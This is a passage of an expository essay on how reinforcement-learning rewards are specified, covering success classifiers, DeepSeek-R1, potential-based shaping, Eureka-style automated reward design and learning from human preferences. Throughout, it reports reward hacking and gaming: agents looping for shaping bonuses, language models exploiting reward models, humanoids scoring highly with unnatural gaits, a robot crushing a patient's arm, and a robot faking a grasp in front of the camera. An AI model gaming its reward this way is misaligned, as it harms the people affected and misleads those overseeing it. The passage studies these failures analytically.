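The weakness is in the third step. The robot will look for anything the classifier scores highly, and the classifier may wrongly accept a situation unlike any in its training images. VICE, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this by adding the situations the robot visits to the examples of failure and retraining the classifier as the robot learns.

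Real successes should still earn the most reward, even though the robot will visit some of them and the classifier will be trained to reject those as well. Suppose that each round of training uses equal numbers of success examples and visited situations, and that a share q of the visited situations are real successes. If the classifier treats all real successes alike, its best output for them is 1/(1 + q). This is 0.91 when one visited situation in ten is a success, and falls to its minimum of 0.5 when all of them are. Situations that resemble none of the success examples get a score near 0.

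The lecture reports a 2023 robot experiment in which Sharma and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of a task. A policy that imitated the demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time. The robot succeeded 62% of the time when it learned from the output of a classifier that was given the demonstrations' final states as examples of success. In 2021, Eysenbach and two colleagues had gone further with a method that has no separate reward. It learns directly from examples of success how likely each action is to lead to success.

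These methods suit people who can recognise success but can't define it, so they fit the third premise of the argument well. The drawback is that a trained model's output now determines what counts as success. The classifier and the robot also learn against each other, which according to Stanford CS 224R can make training unstable.

### Programs that check answers and code

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the success check is a program. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained two language models to solve problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The first, R1-Zero, learned as follows:

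1. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict text but had no further training.
2. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program scored each attempt. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with the correct one. In coding, it ran the model's program on a set of tests.
4. Each attempt received an "advantage", which is its score minus the average for the 16 attempts, divided by their standard deviation.
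5. Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far a single update could change the model.

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. These advantages would be the same if right answers scored 1,000 and wrong ones −7, because step 4 removes the scale.

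Each training step used 32 questions, with multiple attempts at each. After 10,400 steps and about five million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

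DeepSeek chose not to train a neural reward model to score the reasoning. In its experience, models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. Another reason for judging only the final answer was that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

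None of these reasons is that preferences are hard to state. Everyone agrees on what a correct answer to a sum is, and DeepSeek chose a success signal because a program could check it easily and reliably. The most influential recent example of success signals therefore supports using them where the preference is already easy to state, and is much weaker evidence about other tasks.

DeepSeek trained even R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The model's reasoning was still hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek designed an additional reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

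DeepSeek used reward models for questions without a checkable answer. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, suggests that this worked only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

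The benchmark scores in the table show what each stage contributed. The middle column gives the model's scores just before the final stage, after DeepSeek had also trained it on written examples.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
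| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was already almost as good at competition mathematics as the finished model. It was far behind on the last two benchmarks, which count how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, and the final stage brought large gains there. Some of the gain on ArenaHard may be due to DeepSeek's use of that benchmark's prompt format when collecting its helpfulness data. Still, success signals produced most of the model's mathematical ability, while much of what users like came from other methods.

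DeepSeek expects machines to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably verify, but it says a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing changes to real software took too long, and R1 improved little in that area.

Researchers have since extended the method to such tasks. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes a general move from human feedback to rewards a computer can calculate, and lists recent work on agents that write software, operate graphical interfaces and call other programs as tools. But as the tasks have grown longer, many researchers have stopped rewarding only success. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 papers, defines the reward for such agents as one amount for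 completing the task, another for progress at a step, and zero otherwise.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) explains that a success signal gives every step of a long attempt the same credit, so it can't separate useful steps from redundant or mistaken ones. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to judge individual steps, which brings back a judge that the agent can exploit. *Lean4AgenticRL* instead uses a formal language to verify the agent's work at several levels. This keeps the appeal of a program that checks facts, but it no longer rewards only the final outcome.

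### Simple rewards in a rich environment

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesise that an agent can develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising a reward. They suggest that even a simple reward can be enough in a complicated environment, because the environment makes the reward hard to get.

A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to find nuts, store them and remember where they are. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, handle them without breaking them and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately. The paper also proposes that different rewards in different environments lead to different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees.

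If this hypothesis is right, designers don't need a complicated reward to get a capable agent. But the hypothesis is about what agents can learn to do, and people trying to state their preferences also need to know what the agent will actually do. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen could keep it clean by locking the children out. A richer environment gives the agent more such options, so the richness that makes a simple reward enough for intelligence also makes that reward a riskier statement of what people want. The examples of food and cleanliness don't favour yes-or-no signals in particular, since both come in degrees.

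In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton distinguish "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows its consequences, from "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor could learn from exam results; and a scientific agent could learn from measurements of a new material's strength.

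This is the same textbook rule, applied to the whole world instead of a game. Someone still has to pick the signal. Mathewson separates maximising a given reward from the problem of where the reward comes from, and notes that the second takes significant human effort for every new task. Having many measurements to choose from does not reduce that effort much. Exam results are easy to collect, but a student who wants to chat with her grandmother in Spanish may not want a tutor that trains her to pass exams.

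Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal doesn't seem suitable for a general-purpose assistant that should do whatever its user asks. They sketch a solution in which a neural network produces the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count into one number. From time to time she reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

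However, the combination needs weights. If an early run gives the user more steps but less sleep, the weights determine whether that counts as making her fitter. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on its author's personal site, criticises the plan for leaving such questions open.

Silver and Sutton do not explain which measurements should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. They rely only on the user's feedback to settle this. Her reports of satisfaction determine how much each measurement counts, so she never has to write the weights down, but the plan works only as well as the network can infer what she wants from those reports.

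## The case for designing rewards with care

Many things people want from an agent, such as help getting fitter, have no natural pass mark, though a designer can invent one. Suppose an agent negotiates salaries and its designer counts any offer of $50,000 or more as success. The agent will then prefer a certain $50,000 to an even chance of $49,000 or $80,000, because the gamble succeeds only half the time. Many job seekers would take the gamble. The agent also has no reason to accept $49,000 rather than walk out. Setting the reward equal to the salary removes both problems.

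Job seekers usually care about more than salary. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) imagine a working mother who needs a living wage and wants a stubborn negotiator, and a new employee who wants a more versatile one because he hopes to get on well with the company. They point out that it isn't obvious how to write a reward function for versatility, so they gave the language model GPT-3 an example of the style a user wanted. After each negotiation, GPT-3 judged whether the agent being trained had shown that style, and its yes-or-no answer became the reward. In a pilot study, ten users rated agents trained for their own style as significantly closer to what they wanted than agents trained for a different one.

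A yes-or-no success signal doesn't specify how much salary a new employee would give up to be liked. His agent may have to trade one for the other in every negotiation, so somebody has to decide on that trade-off. People usually write graded rewards by trial and error, so bad results may be a reason to improve the method rather than to give up on graded rewards.

### The best reward for learning

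Sorg's idea of using one reward function to judge the agent and another to train it grew out of Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They were thinking of evolution, so they call the designer's measure, which scores the agent's whole history, the fitness function. The optimal reward function doesn't have to resemble it, and is the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments the designer cares about when a particular agent learns from it.

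In their main experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations change from one lifetime to the next. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and a drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking adds nothing to it.

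The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agent learned for 75,000 steps with each. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on eating had a thirst penalty like this, although the fitness function does not include thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because when being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank plenty and ate too little. A positive reward for eating and zero for everything else, the closest this task comes to a success signal, did very poorly.

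In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, so it already knew how to open them when the food arrived.

Penalising thirst rewards the agent for a means to the goal, which Sutton and Barto advise against. It worked here because the researchers judged every reward function by its effect on fitness, which revealed the ones that kept the agent drinking. With this approach, the training reward doesn't have to capture what the designer wants, but she needs a separate measure that does.

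### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Testing thousands of reward functions takes a lot of computing power. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of reward shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so designers don't need to test whether it preserves the task.

The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number for how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its normal reward plus

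γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens in an episode of any length. If the potential is zero in the final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

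For example, an agent starts three squares from the end of a corridor and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start, then −2, −1 and 0. The three steps forward add rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and a step back to the start subtracts 0.7. The table compares this with an ad hoc bonus of 1 for every step forward, with no penalty for stepping back.

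| Course of events | Reward for arriving only | With potential-based shaping | With a bonus of 1 per step forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 3 steps | 0.81 | 3.81 | 3.52 |
| Forward, back, then to the goal (5 steps) | 0.66 | 3.66 | 3.85 |
| Forward and back for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 5.26 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 3 to every row. The ad hoc bonus reverses the ranking, as it did on the grid.

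*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can earn some reward by going round in a loop under potential-based shaping. In the corridor, the first trip forward and back earns 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57. Later trips earn less because of discounting, and all the trips together add up to 3, the same as the agent would get by going straight to the goal, so it gains nothing from looping.

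The ad hoc bonus has the same flaw as the reward that made the bicycle-riding agent ride in circles. In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the 1998 report by the agent's designers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who explain that the agent received no penalty for turning away from the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compare the two kinds of bonus directly in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained agents to cross small grids with a wall or a line of lava in the way. When agents got a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, they failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and nearly every trained agent went round in loops. When the researchers turned the same distances into a potential, agents learned the task in 17 of 20 runs.

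### What the shaping theorem assumes

The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, and there is a limit to how large it can get.
- The shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return. If there is no discounting, every policy must eventually end the episode.
- The potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, including failures.

The last condition is easy to miss. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no step follows the last to subtract what it added. Suppose the corridor has a pit beside the start, and the designer gives the pit a potential of 2. An agent that jumps straight in keeps 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the 0.81 it would earn by reaching the goal. A time limit can also leave some potential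 unsubtracted, since the episode may then stop anywhere, but the effect is small if the limit is long.

Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other bonus of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards. The only exceptions are trivial changes, such as rescaling all the rewards.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy or behave well while learning. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, the potential was negative everywhere except where the episode ended, so stepping into the lava earned a bonus. Halfway along the route this bonus was about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying was never the better choice in the long run, but early in training the agents died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% without shaping. A potential based on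 the shortest open route, rather than the straight-line distance, made them learn faster on this grid. On the easier grid, when the agents could see less of their surroundings, three of ten runs with that potential never learned, while every run without shaping succeeded in learning.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several standard learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. It is therefore another way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice about where to put a designer's knowledge.

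Even among rewards with the same best policy, some are much easier to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for a small textbook grid. Only about 5,000 made the intended behaviour optimal, and these differed widely in how quickly an agent learned from them. In a corridor of 60 squares, equal rewards at regular milestones slowed learning compared with a step penalty and a reward at the goal. Milestone rewards that rose towards the goal sped it up. The paper's algorithm finds good rewards efficiently, but it must be given the right action for every state. It therefore helps a designer teach behaviour she can already specify completely, which she can rarely do in a complicated environment.

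Shaping also preserves every mistake in the original reward, so someone still has to get that reward right. If the commuter's reward function puts too little weight on smoothness, a perfect potential will help the car learn to drive roughly.

### From objectives to weights

In August 2026, Shi and Knox's *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* proposed a three-stage procedure that people with no expertise in reinforcement learning could follow.

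1. **Find the objectives and ways to measure them.** The designer lists what she wants and keeps asking why each item matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. For driving, she ends up with time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort. She then finds something measurable for each, such as the length of the trip in seconds or its cost in dollars.
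2. **Remove duplicates.** She draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others. She can leave one out if she already measures it indirectly, through all of its causes. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set that covers everything she needs.
3. **Set the weights.** The reward is a weighted sum of the remaining measurements. She chooses between pairs of imaginary trips, and each choice rules out some of the possible weights.

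The first stage guards against treating means as ends, because asking people why they want something tends to lead them to the end it serves. The third stage avoids asking people for numbers. Suppose the commuter would accept somewhere between 0 and 16 extra minutes to avoid one hard stop. She first chooses between a 30-minute trip with no hard stops and a 22-minute trip with one. If she takes the smooth trip, she would accept more than 8 extra minutes to avoid a hard stop. The next question tests 12 minutes, and after four answers the range is only one minute wide. With more measurements the geometry is harder, but the number of questions still grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

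Shi and Knox ask only about what the commuter's earlier answers left open, so her answers can never contradict each other, but they can still be wrong. Suppose a hard stop is really worth 6 minutes to her and she gets only the first question wrong. Her remaining answers, all honest, will narrow the range to between 8 and 9 minutes, and no later question can reveal the mistake. If people construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argues, such mistakes are likely. A practical version would need to repeat some questions.

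The procedure also assumes that the designer knows what causes what, and that a weighted sum can represent her preferences. Shi and Knox suggest measuring discomfort by passenger satisfaction, which is itself hard to measure. They have not yet tested the procedure on people or agents. Still, the procedure addresses several of the difficulties with writing rewards more directly than a success signal does, and it keeps the trade-offs.

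### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error. The best-known method is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, tested on 29 simulated robot tasks. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the program code of the environment, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. A robot learns from each of them by reinforcement learning.
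3. A program measures how well each trained robot does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
5. The cycle runs five times, and the best reward function found is the result.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. Many had little in common with the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards yet worked much better. On the simpler set of tasks, scores fell by 29% without the summary in step 4, which suggests that a task score alone doesn't give the language model enough information to improve a reward. Eureka also improved on rewards that people had written. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which features matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

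On 20 of the tasks, the score in step 3 was a plain success signal. Eureka searched for a graded reward that would make the robot succeed more often, much as Singh and colleagues searched for rewards that would raise fitness. A designer can therefore judge an agent by a success signal and train it with a designed reward.

### How well automatic reward design works

Researchers have since published many variations on Eureka, but tested them with different models, tasks and amounts of training. In October 2026, a team from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh released BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods under the same conditions. Their paper, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), compares six of these methods on simulated robots, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards.

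| Method | How it looks for a better reward |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward of each round |
| REvolve | Mutates and combines rewards in several separate populations |
| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of revisions |
| R\* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time, after checking that it ranks successes above failures |
| RDA | Splits the task into parts and has a model rate images of the robot |

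REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the other. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. The team also tested 30 individual design choices, taken from published methods or invented for the study, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the robot's policy that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the last version
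- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking the candidate rewards by how often the robot succeeded at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

The team then tried 24 configurations based on RDA and stopped when one was clearly better. This recipe, ERA-U, adds five simple choices to RDA, such as making the language model explain its design before writing any code. It has no access to the benchmark's score and relies on a model's judgement of the robot's behaviour. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success measure. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and they kept those places when the team left out the tasks used to develop the recipes.

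The team also measured how far the generated rewards were from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, most of the rewards came no closer to the benchmark's, even though the robots improved. Across the tasks, being closer to the benchmark's reward did not predict a better score either. This counts against the premise that a designed reward works only if somebody states the preferences precisely. A reward can train a robot well without matching the benchmark's, as long as there is a reliable score to select it by.

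### High scores for bad behaviour

The team also checked whether the scores were reliable. Two members rated 257 video clips of trained robots on whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. On the about 20 clips that both watched, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. These figures are rough because there were few shared clips and only two raters, both of them authors. They fit the idea that people agree more readily on whether a task is done than on how it should be done.

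The completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). The humanoids had to walk or crawl, and the benchmark rewarded posture, forward speed and low effort. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips reached at least 75% of the benchmark's target, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the reward itself was at fault, the team hand-wrote two simple programs. One made the robot hop along facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both scored about as well as the trained robots.

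One robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward included terms for contact force, but a total over a thousand steps can probably stay high even if one step is disastrous. The robot did badly on the benchmark's separate reward for patients' preferences, which covered at least part of what was missing, but the search did not use that reward.

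These failures are a problem for both careful reward design and yes-or-no success signals. Experts designed the humanoid and patient-care rewards, so expertise was not enough to prevent the failures. A success signal for "the itch is scratched" would also have missed the crushed arm unless its designer had thought to limit the force.

### What is left for the person who defines the score

Automation largely takes over the search for a reward that an agent can learn from. Language models can write the terms, adjust the weights and adapt both to a particular learning method, often better than experts do. But they select rewards by a score, and when the score is wrong, improving the search makes it more effective at exploiting the error. The BIRD team expects the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the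 feedback.

When a model acts as the judge, as in ERA-U, nobody has to program a score, but people still have to specify what counts as good. The team found that some of its task descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera angles hid the relevant part of the scene. Video also doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. The model's ratings differed most from the benchmark scores for the best-scoring robots, where an automatic search most needs to distinguish good from very good.

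People can correct a score without rewriting it. Ma and colleagues accept that a task score may not match what people intend, so they also ran Eureka with a person describing what was wrong with how a simulated humanoid ran. They then showed 20 other people side-by-side videos of the resulting runner and one that Eureka had trained using the score alone. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, which was a little slower but steadier.

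## The case for inferring preferences instead of writing them

Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. It rewarded rolling backwards, with a bonus for height and two smaller terms, and it worked. They also trained the robot without a written reward, using the choices of a person who spent less than an hour watching pairs of short clips and picking whichever looked more like a backflip. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the second method produced the more elegant backflip.

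People can often recognise what they want without being able to write it down. The third response to the difficulty of stating preferences is therefore to collect people's judgements and infer the reward from them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on this idea. The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate a result than to produce it.

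### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model gives each step of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. To learn these numbers from comparisons, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

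Suppose the commuter watches two clips of a car changing lanes. The reward model gives the smooth lane change a total of 3 and the abrupt one 2. The formula predicts she will prefer the smooth one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the totals were 3 and 0, the probability would be 95%. Training adjusts the model's numbers to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

People don't have to say how much better one clip is than another, because the formula calculates the gap in reward from how often they choose it. If they choose it 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and at 95% it is about 3. But when people always give the same answer, the gap could be any large number. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that without some inconsistency in the answers, even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not reveal the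 best policy.

This matters for the car that can arrive, stay parked or crash. Everyone would rank those outcomes in the same order every time, so their answers would not show how much worse a crash is than staying parked. How much risk the car should take depends on that difference. The designer could ask people to compare gambles instead, but people in the Las Vegas casino gave contradictory answers to that kind of question.

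### The experiments of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could train neural networks on fairly complicated tasks. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted in its environment and learned to maximise the reward model's output.
2. A program picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called them equal or said they could not compare them.
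3. The reward model trained on all the answers so far.

The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, and the program chose the pairs on which these models disagreed most. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

With 700 human answers per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents that learned from the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were mixed. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score with a similar learning method, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught agents behaviours that had no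 reward function, such as running on one leg (800 answers) and staying level with other cars (about 1,300). People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found these more consistent than scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, similarly notes that a person judging a language model's answers may not know whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may be sure which of two is more accurate. This fits the experiments Slovic reviewed. But choices have biases too, and a reward model trained on people's choices between the highway programmes would learn to give extra weight to lives saved.

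Leike and colleagues stress that this approach separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. People judge results, and the agent has to work out which actions led to them. Success signals also leave the agent free to choose how it reaches a result.

Their second assumption, that evaluating is easier than producing, does not hold for every task. Checking a bare "yes" or "no" answer to a hard question can be as hard as finding it, although an explanation would make checking easier. For results too complicated for people to judge alone, the researchers propose training agents to help judge them, then using that help to train more capable agents.

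People can also misjudge what they see. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### A ranking without a pass mark

A comparison is also a yes-or-no answer, to the question "Is this attempt better than that one?" But it measures two attempts against each other rather than against a fixed standard, as a success signal does.

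Comparisons remain useful when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. A success signal gives each of ten failed backflips a 0, but a person can still say which came closest. If all ten succeed, she can still prefer the more elegant ones. But her comparisons don't show whether any attempt was good enough.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied this problem in language models that generate several answers and return the one with the highest reward. On a hard question, that answer may be the least bad of several unacceptable ones. In their experiments, such failures more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

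One solution is to let people reject all the options. The reward model then scores each answer relative to rejection, so a reward of 0 means that people would be as likely to accept the answer as to reject it, and a reward of 1 means they would accept it 73% of the time. Developers can then set a minimum acceptable reward, which can be higher for factual questions than for creative ones. A system that gave no answer unless one met the minimum had 70% fewer failures.

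Without a fixed zero, a reward model can also reverse the task. With the grid's reward of −1 per step, for example, every two-step clip totals −2, and with a reward of +1 per step, every two-step clip would total 2. The difference between any two such clips is zero either way, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same answers from people and cannot distinguish the two reward functions. But changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes an agent avoid the goal for ever instead of hurrying to it.

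Knox and colleagues found that reward learning performed extremely badly on small grids of this kind unless they corrected for the problem. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. A success signal given once at the end does not need this correction, because the agent cannot get more reward by taking longer.

### People judge where a clip is heading

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge a clip only by what happens in it, as the usual method assumes. They give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall when its clip ends, and the other escapes a crash with only a scrape. Within the clips, only the second car loses any reward, but most people would probably prefer its driving.

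They suggest using regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the best return available from that point on. With −1 per step, an agent six steps from the goal starts with a V of −6. Suppose one clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, which leaves it four steps away. Its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. Another clip shows it taking two steps away from the goal, which leaves it eight steps away. Its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual method predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. If the same formula uses regret instead, with lower regret counting as better, it gives a 98% probability that they prefer the first clip.

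To test this on people, the researchers taught 50 of them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses along the way. The participants then made 1,812 comparisons between short clips. The regret formula predicted their answers better than the usual one, with an average error of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. This means the regret formula typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the usual formula about 54%, so neither predicted individual answers well. Both produced near-optimal driving with plenty of comparisons, but the regret formula did so more often with few.

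Marklund and colleagues proved that reward learning can confuse means with ends, and these results make that a practical concern too. The confusion can also help. When Christiano and colleagues used 1,400 computer-generated answers per robot task, their agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to reward. This amounts to accidental reward shaping, without the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping.

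Designers can avoid much of the confusion by showing people whole episodes. If two episodes start in the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part, both formulas give the same prediction. This is another reason to judge finished outcomes, as with a success signal. However, Christiano and colleagues estimate that each comparison of whole episodes takes about ten times as much human time as a comparison of short clips.

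### What happens under strong optimisation

A reward model only approximates people's judgements, and an agent that trains against it for long enough tends to find its mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

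Language models show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model's overall performance rose and then fell during training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model with eight billion parameters began to exploit its reward model after 1,600 training steps, and that its reward collapsed after 2,500. Higher scores from the reward model went with better answers, as judged by another language model, but less so above a score of about 0.8. Capping the reward kept training steady for this model but seemed to make little difference for another.

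More feedback helps less than one might hope. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to stand in for people. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each new question, a small model picked the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 answers, and the large model scored that choice. The researchers recorded the highest average score each small model reached as the number of answers grew.

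The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well, which also implies rapidly diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the answers.

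Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how far training moves a model from where it started, and relax this limit only slowly as they collect more comparisons. DeepSeek had a similar concern when it used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training. Developers can also retrain the reward model on new feedback, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

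This is a serious objection to using a learned reward without limit. It is weaker as an argument for success signals, because a success check can be a trained model too.

### A written reward as evidence

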